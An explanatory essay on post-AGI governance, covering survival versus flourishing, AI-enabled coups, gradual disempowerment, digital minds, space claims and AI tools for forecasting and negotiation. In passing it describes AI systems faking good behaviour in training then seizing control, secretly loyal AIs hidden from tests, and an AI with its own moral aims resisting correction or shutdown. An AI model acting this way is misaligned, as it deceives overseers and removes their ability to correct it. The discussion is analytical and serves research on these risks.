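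The average value is 10% and the average risk is 20%, as in the main example. But 95% of catastrophes happen in the badly run world. Someone who learns that they have averted a catastrophe should therefore expect a future worth 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%. This means survival work does about a fifth as much good as it first seemed to.

This assumes that the work prevents the same fraction of catastrophes in both worlds. If it instead cut the risk by one percentage point in each, the gain would be 0.001 again, with no discount. Work that helps well-run societies avoid rare accidents might be closer to the second case.

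The correlation could also run the other way. Larks, a commenter on the announcement, argued that competition between companies and countries has been a great source of human progress but also drives the risk from AI. A single world power might be safer but worse to live under. If the dangerous world in the table had the 19% future, averting a catastrophe would save a future worth 18.1%, nearly twice the average. Ben West thought his own estimate of the risk depended mostly on technical questions, such as how hard alignment is, that have little to do with how good the future would be.

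MacAskill replied to West that if one person's work makes the difference between survival and extinction, then nobody else had reduced a risk that could have been reduced, which suggests that the world is badly run. This is reasonable if the work was an easy and obvious precaution, but less convincing if it was a difficult technical discovery that even a well-run society might not have made in time.

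### Actions that affect both

Many actions change both S and F, and the model can handle them if someone can estimate both effects. For example, a surveillance programme might raise S from 80% to 88% but lower F from 10% to 9%. Expected value would then fall slightly, from 0.080 to 0.079, even though the programme would remove two fifths of the risk. Preparing for a nuclear war might raise both S and F. MacAskill thinks such a war would do lasting harm even if humanity survived, because it would destroy many of the leading democracies.

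People may disagree about which quantity an action affects. West gave the example of granting rights to digital beings, which would protect them from harm but might leave humans so outnumbered that they lost power. Another commenter, JackM, replied that a world full of happy digital beings could be a flourishing one whoever was in charge. The two commenters could agree about every consequence of granting these rights and still disagree about whether doing so raised F.

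During the debate week, jackva objected in *jackva's Quick takes* that few projects predictably help only one of the two goals. The choice between them still affects some priorities, however. In Tremlett's symposium, OscarD suggested that work on keeping AI systems under control looks especially good if survival matters most, while work on digital minds looks better if flourishing does. He thought that a more careful transition to superintelligence would serve both goals.

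### Measuring F

Each person defines the "best feasible future" by their own expectations, so F depends partly on what they can imagine. Someone who comes to believe much better futures are possible will lower their estimate of F, even if nothing in the world has changed. MacAskill argues that F is 10% or less. John expects a spacefaring civilisation to achieve about 0.0001% of all possible value, and admits he has no well-grounded explanation for the number. With S at 0.8, his figure would make the flourishing problem about four million times as large as the survival problem.

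A donor can compare two projects without knowing how good the best feasible future would be. Raising S from 80% to 81% increases expected value by 1.25%, and so does making surviving futures 1.25% better, whether F is 10% or 0.0001%. The best feasible future matters only for how much more each kind of work could achieve. If S is 80% and F is 10%, survival work can multiply expected value by at most 1.25, and flourishing work by at most 10. The donor still has to judge whether a project would make the future 1.25% better, which is difficult.

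Very low estimates also create a problem for the definition of survival. John's 0.0001% is well below the 0.1% threshold for a near-zero future. If events this century locked in a happy civilisation of that kind, it would count as a failure to survive under the model, and efforts to prevent the lock-in would raise S. For someone with John's views, much of what Forethought calls flourishing work would therefore be survival work.

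### Negative futures

MacAskill and Trammell assume that F is positive. Risks of astronomical suffering count towards F and could make it negative. If S were 0.8 and F were −0.1, the future's expected value would be −0.08, and eliminating the risk of catastrophe would lower it to −0.10. The formula would still give the right total, but it would no longer make sense to treat the risk of catastrophe as a problem to solve.

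JackM argued that this makes flourishing the more robust aim, since improving the future is good whether or not survival is good. MacAskill agreed and said this was part of his motivation for the work, but he accepted West's point that a particular attempt to improve the future may be far from robust.

Survival work can be harmful even if F is positive on average. Suppose the future is worth 22% in the well-run world and −2% in the badly run one, with the same risks as before. The average is still 10%. But since 95% of catastrophes happen in the badly run world, the futures that survival work saves would be worth −0.8% on average.

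## What post-AGI governance work consists of

MacAskill and Trammell thought the case for flourishing work was most likely to fail on tractability, so the case depends heavily on what people in the field propose to do. Most of these proposals belong to post-AGI governance, which is work on how people should arrange power, rights, resources and decisions once AGI exists, and on what they need to settle beforehand.

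Post-AGI governance differs from AI safety because many of its problems would remain even if every AI system reliably did what its owner wanted. AI takeover would then be a much smaller worry, but a general could still order a robot army to arrest the government, and the army's obedience would make this easier. Most people could still lose their wages, and a company could still claim the asteroids. The two fields overlap, since AI safety also covers deliberate misuse. Ordinary AI policy mostly deals with systems already in use, through rules on privacy, copyright, liability for accidents and similar matters. People writing those rules can assume that employers need workers and that governments need taxpayers and soldiers, while post-AGI governance deals with what happens when they no longer do.

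In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill names six priority areas: preventing autocracy after AGI, governing projects to build superintelligence, deep space, AI character, AI rights, and AI tools for reasoning and coordination. He describes his ideas as closer to proof of concept than finished proposals. One reader noticed that the ideas lead back to familiar goals such as peace, democracy and good government, and wondered whether this was a little suspicious. Because the goals are familiar, people can support much of the work without being longtermists. Moorhouse wrote in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that longtermism rarely affects which of Forethought's topics he would prioritize, because they could matter enormously within our lifetimes.

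### A century of progress in a decade

Much of the urgency comes from the forecast in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, March 2025) that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. At the time, the world's research effort was growing by less than 5% a year, while the computing power used in the largest AI training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms roughly tripled the effect of that computing power each year, and improvements made after training perhaps tripled it again. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the combined growth at more than thirtyfold a year, so total research effort would grow far faster once AI did a large share of it.

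They illustrate this by replaying the past century at ten times the speed, starting in 1925. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Because AI would speed up technology much more than human thought, another version keeps the century at its normal length but has everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Progress would speed up most in mathematics and computer science, while slow or expensive experiments would hold back drug development and high-energy physics.

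MacAskill and Moorhouse list ten kinds of "grand challenge" that could follow.

| Grand challenge | Example |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems fake good behaviour in training and seize control later |
| Highly destructive technologies | One large hangar holds an insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth |
| Concentration of power | A dictator's automated police never refuse an order |
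| Value lock-in | A regime keeps replacing its AI workforce with copies of one loyal original |
| AI agents and digital minds | Companies train AI systems to prefer servitude |
| Space governance | One country claims most of the solar system's resources |
| New competitive pressures | Countries that neglect safety outgrow those that do not |
| Disruption of reasoning | AI spreads false beliefs, or people become too wary to accept good advice |
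| Abundance | Society becomes enormously rich but fails to share the gains |
| Unknown unknowns | New discoveries overturn existing plans |

Grand challenges include more than existential risks. For example, a technology that let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1% of all resources would be a grand challenge, even though 99% would remain for everyone else. AI takeover and new weapons already have their own fields, so post-AGI governance concentrates on the other challenges. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some of these will arise, or the best chance to solve them will pass, before superintelligent AI can help.

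### AI-enabled coups

Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. If loyal AI systems did those jobs, a few people could take over a country and stay in power without anyone else's cooperation. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill summarises three dangers from the 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. Leaders might openly make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to an institution. Someone might give a system a secret loyalty that stays hidden during tests and normal use until they need it. Or a small group might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

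To prevent this, developers could train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. They could also test systems for hidden loyalties and restrict access so that even senior executives could not use a system however they liked. Governments could buy military AI from several companies and have more than one branch oversee it.

Using several suppliers helps only if loyal forces can stop disloyal ones. Suppose three companies each supply a third of an army's AI, and each company's systems independently have a 10% chance of being secretly loyal to the same plotter. The plotter's chance of controlling enough of the army is 0.1% if they need all of it and 27% if a third is enough. With a single supplier, it would be 10% in either case.

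The most serious doubt is about who would enforce the safeguards. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of Interest* points out that the US executive branch has strong reason to check whether government AI secretly favours its developer or a foreign power, but no incentive to look for a hidden loyalty to itself. All the institutions that can now test the most advanced models belong to that branch. Congress or the courts could commission their own tests, but they would need technical staff and access to the models.

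The rules that the AI itself should follow are also hard to write. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a system instructed to obey both the President and the Constitution, and ask how confident it must be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses. If it refuses too readily, AI systems will overrule elected leaders on doubtful points of law, but if it refuses only when nearly certain, it will assist any coup backed by a plausible legal opinion.

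A coup could make an AI takeover easier, as could a dictator's reliance on AI. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that the plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to control those systems.

By late 2026, this strand consisted of the original report, the 80,000 Hours profile on power concentration and some more specialised research. Banerjee's *Secretly Loyal AIs* builds on the report to examine how someone could create such a system and how to prevent it. A more recent article by Torges covers weak points in military AI command. Most of the safeguards are still proposals.

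### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argued that institutions serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people's labour, so they have reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Labour has earned about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. If AI did the work, most people would lose both their bargaining power as workers and the income that gives them influence as consumers.

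Governments could become less responsive in the same way. Rentier states, which depend on oil or similar revenue, need less from their citizens than states that rely on taxing their people, and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. A government that depended on taxes from AI companies might resemble a rentier state, and could also use automated police to predict and prevent protests. Culture would also lose a safeguard. An ideology that ruined or killed its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

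This can happen without anyone planning it, because a company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that does not, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Attempts to protect people in one area can make them more vulnerable in another. For example, if the state supported everyone with taxes on AI, people would depend less on employers, but the state would have more power over them and would no longer need their taxes.

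Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people are richer than ever but decide very little. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which remain marginal within modern states even though their artists have better tools and larger audiences than before. In the extreme outcome, AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

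Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the problem first, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets and tax AI revenue. AI delegates could represent people's interests. But countries that limited AI might fall behind those that did not, so Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. They admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

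#### Whether everyone would lose power

Davidson, who co-wrote the report on coups, doubts that gradual disempowerment is a separate risk. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he presents as rough notes, he argues that if AI systems own nothing, all income goes to human owners of capital. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could take more than half in tax and give that money to people. Humans would still pay for most culture, so they would influence what AI produced.

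He accepts that competition could leave most people powerless, but cannot see how it would disempower the few dozen people who control the leading governments and AI companies. Aligned AI systems would warn these people of the danger, and the group would be small enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

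This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but people who own no capital could still lose theirs. Davidson himself thinks elites could let markets disempower everyone else without trying to seize power. Safeguards against coups would not prevent that. His argument also depends on what "aligned" means. An AI that does whatever its developer asks could help the developer outcompete rivals at everyone else's expense. The argument is stronger if aligned AI also tells people the truth and represents their interests.

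Davidson also tries to construct the best case for the opposing view. In his scenario, about 20 leading companies and hundreds of smaller ones sell AI, and people gain an advantage by using systems that spend some resources on their own worthless aims. Users adopt beliefs that justify this and choose AI advisers that play down the danger. Those who object use less AI, so they control less and less of the economy. If AI systems start with 1% of all assets, and their holdings grow by 30% a year while everyone else's grow by 10%, they would control half after about 28 years. Davidson thinks a gradual process would leave time to respond, which he sees as a reason to put off work on it, but in his scenario many people no longer want to respond.

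Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects much more resistance. He objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and that society slides towards disaster in them without serious opposition. People act on their expectations, as when bank customers who fear a collapse cause one by withdrawing their money. The prospect of AGI could therefore cause major social conflict before AGI exists. Kulveit and colleagues answer a similar objection by arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the governments and public opinion that might restrain them. Jedlička gives good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but conflict could also end in an authoritarian government.

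There is little direct evidence so far. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations between people and chatbots for signs that users have adopted distorted beliefs or acted on them. Among conversations that users had rated, signs of distorted beliefs increased markedly from June 2025. A change in who uses or rates chatbots could explain part of the increase. The findings also concern individuals, not whether companies and governments still need people. At the workshop on post-AGI outcomes, Tianyi Qiu of Peking University presented work closer to the cultural argument. The workshop summary describes an empirical study of feedback loops in which AI output changes what people write and so entrenches certain beliefs.

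The field still lacks an agreed way to detect gradual disempowerment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that defines it clearly, even for military systems alone. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that the research was at a "beta" stage. The research has produced papers, workshops and a few early measurements, but limits on AI ownership and autonomy are still only proposals.

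### Governing a superintelligence project

If the intelligence explosion is fast, the organisation that controls the first superintelligence could become something like a world government, even if nobody intended it to. Someone has to decide whose orders the AI follows and who can change its instructions, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If the AI soon did more than 99% of the world's economic work, the board would decide what happened next, including whether to give power back. MacAskill therefore prefers a project run by several countries, or by one country that distributes power widely.

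MacAskill and Hadshar propose a model for AGI governance based on Intelsat, the US-led project in which many countries built the first global network of communications satellites. The countries began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join. MacAskill wants major new laws and institutions to expire after perhaps 20 years unless governments renew them. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years.

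An interim agreement's expiry date protects only those who still have bargaining power when it arrives, and a country that has handed AI development to a joint project may have nothing left to withhold. A long interim period is also risky when technology is changing quickly. At ten times the usual pace, the nine years between Intelsat's interim and permanent agreements would include 90 years of technological change. MacAskill suggests that an agreement could instead expire after a certain amount of computation, which would solve the timing problem but not restore anyone's bargaining power.

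Other countries might keep some power through the supply of computer chips, which depends on Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. MacAskill suggests that US allies build more data centres and more factories for the most advanced chips, though he warns that such measures could encourage an arms race.

Rivals could also agree, before anyone knows who will win, to share power afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of all of them. Once a country has won, it has no incentive to share, so the agreement must be enforceable even against a country with superintelligence. Forethought has published its study of Intelsat and a 2026 series on international AGI projects, but this kind of power-sharing is still a proposal.

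Whoever builds superintelligence also has to choose its character. AI companies already publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. MacAskill wants AI advisers that question a politician's aims instead of flattering them. He thinks good character could help even after an AI takeover, because an AI that cared somewhat about people might let them keep a flourishing society on Earth. The main worry is that an AI with moral aims of its own may be less willing to let people correct it or shut it down. MacAskill accepts that this trade-off with safety may be serious. He also expects companies to prefer predictable models to ones that are uncertain about ethics and try to find out what is good. The independent testing organisation that Forethought proposed in March 2026 could at least check whether companies' models behave as promised.

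### Dividing wealth when labour is worth little

If people can no longer earn a living, someone has to decide how to share what machines produce. This affects power as well as income. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* raises the concern that AI able to replace labour would weaken society's incentives to care about people, while making existing powers more effective and harder to displace. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare the main proposals by how much control over capital each would give citizens.

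| Proposal | What people receive | Their control over capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Voluntary gifts from the owners of machines | None |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the government | They elect the politicians who tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from capital the state owns | The state also votes as a shareholder on their behalf |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares in companies | They can vote as shareholders |
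| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Their own machines, with a device to stop them | They can shut the machines down |

A kill switch would let people stop machines, much as workers can now stop work by striking. Trammell and Ho concede that this may sound cartoonish and that installing ways to destroy critical infrastructure could be extremely dangerous. They include the idea to show how far control over capital could go.

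People who want citizens to control capital fear that a government could stop paying a basic income once nobody needed citizens' labour. Industrialisation made educated city workers valuable, and living close together helped them organise and demand political rights. Trammell and Ho reply that almost every developed country already makes large payments to elderly and disabled people whose labour it does not value highly. This is encouraging, but those governments still depend on the work and taxes of everyone else.

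Citizens could also buy shares themselves with a cash income. Trammell and Ho give three reasons the state might provide shares instead. People may save too little, widespread ownership may protect everyone from the political power of the richest, and the state may be able to manage investments more cheaply. But shares would not provide complete security, because a government able to cancel a basic income might also be able to confiscate them.

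Small versions of some of these schemes exist. Alaska's sovereign wealth fund pays dividends to residents, while Norway's helps to pay for public services. In both places, most people can still earn wages. Schemes large enough to replace wages remain proposals.

### The legal standing of digital minds

MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, because they could reproduce much faster than humans and live where humans cannot. Early decisions about their rights could last because AI systems enforce them, or because owners have become used to the profits.

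Companies have an incentive to sell AI companions that seem to have feelings, whether or not the feelings are real. But they also benefit from owning AI systems, which gives them a reason to train the systems to deny being sentient. An AI's statements about itself may therefore be poor evidence of whether it is sentient. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares the danger to the treatment of broiler chickens, which breeders have selected to grow about four times as fast as chickens did in the 1950s.

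Possible welfare rights for digital minds include protection from torture and the option of being turned off. A right to be turned off permanently would have to cover copies, because an owner could otherwise reload an earlier version of a mind that had chosen to stop. Economic rights could include the right to own property, make contracts and sue. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest minimum design standards for sentient digital minds, which should be able to express their interests accurately and refuse tasks for good reasons.

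If AI systems had equal voting rights, a single company running ten billion copies of one AI could outvote humans. The field is divided over economic rights, which could make a sudden takeover less likely but gradual disempowerment more likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI systems able to earn money and hold property would have less reason to deceive people or seize power. Kulveit and colleagues want the option of restricting AI ownership, and Davidson's argument that humans would stay rich is simplest if AI systems own nothing.

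MacAskill thinks discussion so far has focused mostly on AI consciousness and welfare, and too little on economic and political rights for AIs. Anthropic has hired staff to work on AI welfare, and he wants other companies to do the same. He also wants companies and governments to adopt statements of principle, even vague ones. Fuller schemes of rights are still proposals, and MacAskill says he has no good answer to what a flourishing society of humans and digital beings would look like.

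### Space governance

The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the sun's energy. A country or company that captured much of the rest could outgrow all its rivals without attacking anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia's fiftyfold territorial expansion between the mid-1500s and 1900, which was partly due to better weapons. Modern Russia still owes much of its power to that land. Outside the solar system, the first settlers might keep whatever they reached.

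MacAskill suggests restricting large claims in space until people have had time to decide how to divide it. The restrictions could take effect only once an intelligence explosion was under way or the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. He also thinks a clause requiring international agreement before anyone claims resources beyond the solar system might meet little opposition today, because few officials expect the question to arise soon. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty has lasted almost unchanged. In 2025, he and Moorhouse expected major new agreements by around 2027.

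A participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* objected that a great power with a decisive advantage could ignore a treaty, and that governments or companies could override it later. Moorhouse agreed that we should not expect binding treaties to hold, but gave other reasons to study space. Data centres in orbit might affect how AGI develops, satellites matter for peace and security, and automated manufacturing could bring expansion into space within decades. He added that some policies would not require a treaty.

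He added that he did not think space governance should be "the next big cause in EA". MacAskill makes a stronger case for working on it, describing decisions about who owns distant resources as decisions about almost everything that will ever happen. The two positions are compatible if the stakes are enormous but few people can do anything useful yet. If no treaty can restrain a dominant country, preventing any country from becoming dominant may do more for space governance than writing better space law.

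Forethought is running a research programme on space, which has produced articles, but MacAskill's treaty clause and conditional limits are still only suggestions.

### Viatopia

MacAskill calls the aim that unites these strands viatopia, an intermediate state from which society is very likely to reach a near-best future. He suggests it could be a long reflection, in which existential risk is low and nothing is urgent, so people can work out what to do with most of the resources they will ever have. It could also be a grand bargain, in which groups with different values divide the universe among themselves.

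Preventing coups would keep many groups able to reflect or bargain. Temporary agreements would let these groups correct early mistakes, and limits on space claims would stop one group from taking everything while the others were still deliberating. AI character would affect the advice the groups received, and decisions about digital minds would determine who took part. Each strand is also valuable on its own, so someone who finds viatopia too vague can still support work on coups or AI welfare.

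The vagueness is a problem, however, because to recognise a viatopia we have to judge which societies are likely to end well without knowing what the best futures are like. MacAskill favours conditions that would help people find this out, but choosing those conditions also requires a judgment about how moral progress happens.

His own model of the future's value also gives some support to the concentration of power that viatopia is meant to avoid. In the earlier example of five moral questions, each with even odds of being answered correctly, the future's expected value was about 24% when the answers were independent but 52% when they were all right or all wrong together. A single ruler could therefore be better than many decision-makers, even if the ruler's judgment on each question was no better than theirs.

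MacAskill acknowledges this implication but gives several reasons to resist it. People who seek power for good ends may misjudge how they will use it or whom to trust with it. Cooperative plans are also more likely to succeed, because other people want them to. He also thinks that the most is at stake in scenarios where people have a good chance of converging on the right moral views and acting on them. There, he would rather keep many views in a position to persuade one another or trade than help one set of values win. The calculation also depends on how good the ruler's judgment is. If the ruler has a 20% chance of being right about everything and is otherwise wrong about everything, the expected value falls to about 23%, slightly below what the separate decision-makers would achieve.

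## AI tools for reasoning and collective decisions

People building a viatopia have to work out what is good and reach agreements with others who see it differently. AI for epistemics means building AI tools that help people and institutions find out what is true, reason, negotiate and decide. Respondents to MacAskill's February 2026 survey ranked the area joint third out of nine. Its supporters argue that better judgment helps with every later problem, including those nobody has foreseen, and that the tools could be ready before the hardest decisions have to be made.

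Lukas Finnveden applied this argument to AI takeover. Very few powerful people want AI to take over, so if it does, the most likely reason is that someone underestimated the danger. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), he wrote that his probability of a takeover would more than halve if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. He thinks most extinction risk also comes from such "unforced errors".

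His estimate assumes that people who see a danger will act on it. Companies in a race might all understand the risk and carry on anyway. Better forecasts would not solve that problem, but a deal might if each company could check that the others were keeping to it. The field therefore has good reason to include tools for negotiation as well as reasoning.

### From a project list to design sketches

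Finnveden explained in his January 2024 list, now hosted by Forethought, that the work might be urgent because AI might learn to automate AI research or design weapons before it can give good advice about either. This is a reason to doubt the common view that hard questions can wait because AI will help to answer them.

He also thought that early choices could have lasting effects. If people's beliefs become bad enough, they may lose the judgment needed to recognise better ones. An institution can take years to earn trust, so one that people will need in 2030 may have to start building its record now. Rivals may agree to trust a method only before either side knows what answers it will give. For example, two political parties might accept an AI system as a fair judge of economic policy today, but once it rules against one of them, that party has a reason to call it unreliable.

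Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, made the case for such tools to people who work on existential risk. It covers tools for understanding problems, tools for coordination, and tools for specific dangers, such as automated alignment research and screening for dangerous viruses. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thought, without giving a calculation, that perhaps 30% of people in the field should already be working to speed up these tools, and that the right share could later exceed half. The 30% includes people automating AI safety research, so they were not proposing that this many people work on epistemics.

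Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) took the next step by describing possible products. Its 19 technologies range from personal assistants that warn users before they do something they might regret to systems that monitor treaties without revealing secrets. The sketches are meant to help people imagine the tools and encourage builders to start. In *Some tools for collective epistemics* (2026), which announced the part on shared information, Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut said they hoped that making it easier to track what is trustworthy would lead to a society that rewards honesty.

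### Forecasting systems

A forecasting system takes a question about the future and returns a probability. The goal in Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) is a system that anyone can query as easily as Google and that forecasts as well as superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the event happens, and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

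Finnveden expects developers to train these systems differently depending on how far ahead they forecast. For events in the next few days, one AI could write questions about tomorrow's news, another could forecast the answers, and a third could score the forecasts against the next day's paper. This would produce huge amounts of training data.

For events one to twelve months ahead, developers would have fewer results to learn from. They could tell different copies of a model to reason in different ways, see which forecast best, and train later models on the successful kinds of reasoning. Beyond a year, there would be almost no results, so people would have to judge the reasoning itself, using what they had learned from shorter forecasts, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work. Finnveden also wants a separate team to train AI advisers to mislead people subtly, to test whether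 anyone notices.

Another method, past-casting, is to train a model only on old text and then ask it about events that have since happened. Keeping later information out of the training text is difficult. A news article from 2019 may include a correction from 2021, and even a small leak can make a model look much better at forecasting than it is.

Early results in AI forecasting were encouraging. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched for relevant news and made forecasts on questions from public forecasting platforms. Its average Brier score, on which lower is better, was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the combined forecasts of the platforms' users. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, its ongoing test of AI forecasters. Superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted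 Brier score of 0.081, and the best model had 0.101. From a linear trend, the institute projected that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026.

Most of these questions have clear answers that arrive within months. A government deciding whether to allow a superintelligence project would want to know what would happen over many years if it said yes and if it said no, but it could observe only one of the two. A good record on short-term questions is therefore strong evidence that AI can predict whether a bill will pass, but much weaker evidence that it can estimate the risk of a takeover.

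Good forecasts also have to reach people who will use them. Few institutions have adopted forecasting by humans, although it has a good record. Finnveden guesses that this is because professions change slowly and skilled forecasters don't outperform established experts by enough to displace them. He expects AI forecasting to spread more easily, since AI developers already evaluate their systems quantitatively and AI will eventually have many other advantages over human experts.

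### Checking claims and tracing sources

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets users add notes that correct posts or give context. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. AI systems began writing some of these notes in 2025, but people still decide which ones appear.

Community notes prevent more sharing when they appear quickly. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), Slaughter and colleagues followed about 40,000 posts for which users had proposed notes, and estimated what would have happened without them. Reposts fell by about 46% after a note appeared, but by under 12% over a post's whole life, because most of the reposting had already happened. If AI can write equally good notes within minutes, it could prevent much more of the spread of false information.

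Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes extending such notes to the whole internet. One AI system would write a note backed by a longer report, and another would predict whether a broad range of readers would find it helpful. If the prediction was positive, the note would appear at once, and readers' actual ratings would later correct the predictions. This would be faster than waiting for a vote, but it would weaken the reason people trust the notes, which is that their political opponents have approved them.

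Cost would not be a serious obstacle for widely read posts. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. Forethought estimates that each post would take about 1,000 tokens and cost one to ten cents, which is trivial for a post with 10,000 readers. A tool that checked every sentence for misleading rhetoric would be more expensive. For someone who reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on each, the tool would use about three million tokens an hour if it called an AI model five times per sentence. That would cost at least a dollar an hour, and possibly hundreds of dollars.

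A related tool would track how reliable people and organisations are. It would collect a politician's public statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and check each kind separately. A reader might then learn that the politician describes the present accurately but rarely keeps promises. The designers expect the tool to attract lawsuits. They also suggest measuring how interesting the claims are, because someone who says only obvious things would have a perfect record.

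The most ambitious proposal, provenance tracing, would show where any claim came from. The system would split a document into claims, follow each back through its citations to the original data, and score the reliability of every step. It would also look for circular citations, where several sources appear to confirm a claim but all depend on one another.

If the system judges each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all the steps in a ten-step chain right only about 60% of the time. Forethought acknowledges this problem and adds that the system would be most useful at a large scale, so its builders would get little feedback while it was small. They could start with a simpler product, such as a button that checks whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it.

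### Deliberation and negotiation

The best-known experiment on AI and group discussion tested the "Habermas Machine", a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted several statements that the group might endorse, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose the one with the broadest predicted support. The members then criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

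More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments. When participants compared the AI's statements with those of a human mediator, they preferred the AI's 56% of the time, a modest lead. Group members also tended to hold more similar views afterwards. The human mediator was a randomly chosen participant, so the experiments do not show that AI is better than a professional mediator. The groups also had nothing at stake, and agreeing on a paragraph about immigration is much easier than agreeing on who will give up territory or market share.

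To deal with such conflicts, negotiation tools would give each side its own AI delegate, which would learn what that side wanted and ask about anything unclear. The delegates would then talk to a neutral AI mediator, which could use confidential information to look for a deal without passing it on. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept as little as $80. They may miss a deal that would benefit both if they bluff, but if each tells the mediator its true limit in confidence, the mediator can propose $90.

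But the buyer can get a lower price by telling the mediator that $85 is their limit, and the seller also has a reason to exaggerate. Economists have proved that, under fairly general conditions, no set of rules can remove this incentive and still produce every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. An AI mediator would face the same limit, even though it could process more proposals and keep secrets better than a human.

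AI could do more to help check whether both sides are keeping an agreement. Suppose two AI companies would each limit the size of their training runs if they knew the other was doing the same, but neither will let its rival's inspectors see its code. An AI inspector could examine everything, report only whether the company was complying, and then be erased. Forethought gives arms inspection as a similar case. Such inspectors would make possible some deals that currently fail for lack of trust, provided both sides could satisfy themselves that the inspector was neutral and secure. In early 2026, AI systems were not secure enough for very high-stakes negotiations, so builders were looking at smaller disputes, such as those inside a single organisation.

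### Tests of honesty and the evidence on persuasion

All of these tools depend on a truthful AI model. Forethought proposes a public set of tests for what it calls epistemic virtue, with regular rankings for journalists and other interested readers. Several of the tests involve changing one detail of a prompt to see whether the answer changes. Testers could check whether a model favours its developer by describing a safety failure there, then the same failure at a rival, and comparing the model's judgments. They could check for flattery by asking the model to assess the same argument twice, first presented as the user's own and then as an opponent's.

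Testers could also check whether events that a model gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. A stricter test, "pedantic mode", would list everything a careful reader might take an answer to mean and penalise the model if any of it was false. Finnveden also suggests testing whether people answer questions about a topic less accurately after discussing related topics with an AI. If they do, the AI may be misleading them even if each of its statements is true.

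Developers may train their models to do well on whatever the tests measure, so testers would have to keep changing the tests. An imperfect test could still be useful, because without one companies have less incentive to improve.

Research on persuasion shows why the tests are needed. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello and colleagues instructed an AI model to argue with 2,190 Americans against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Participants' confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The AI helped people towards the truth on a subject where many researchers had expected facts to make little difference.

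In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom each talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions about how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Giving people many facts and figures worked best. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

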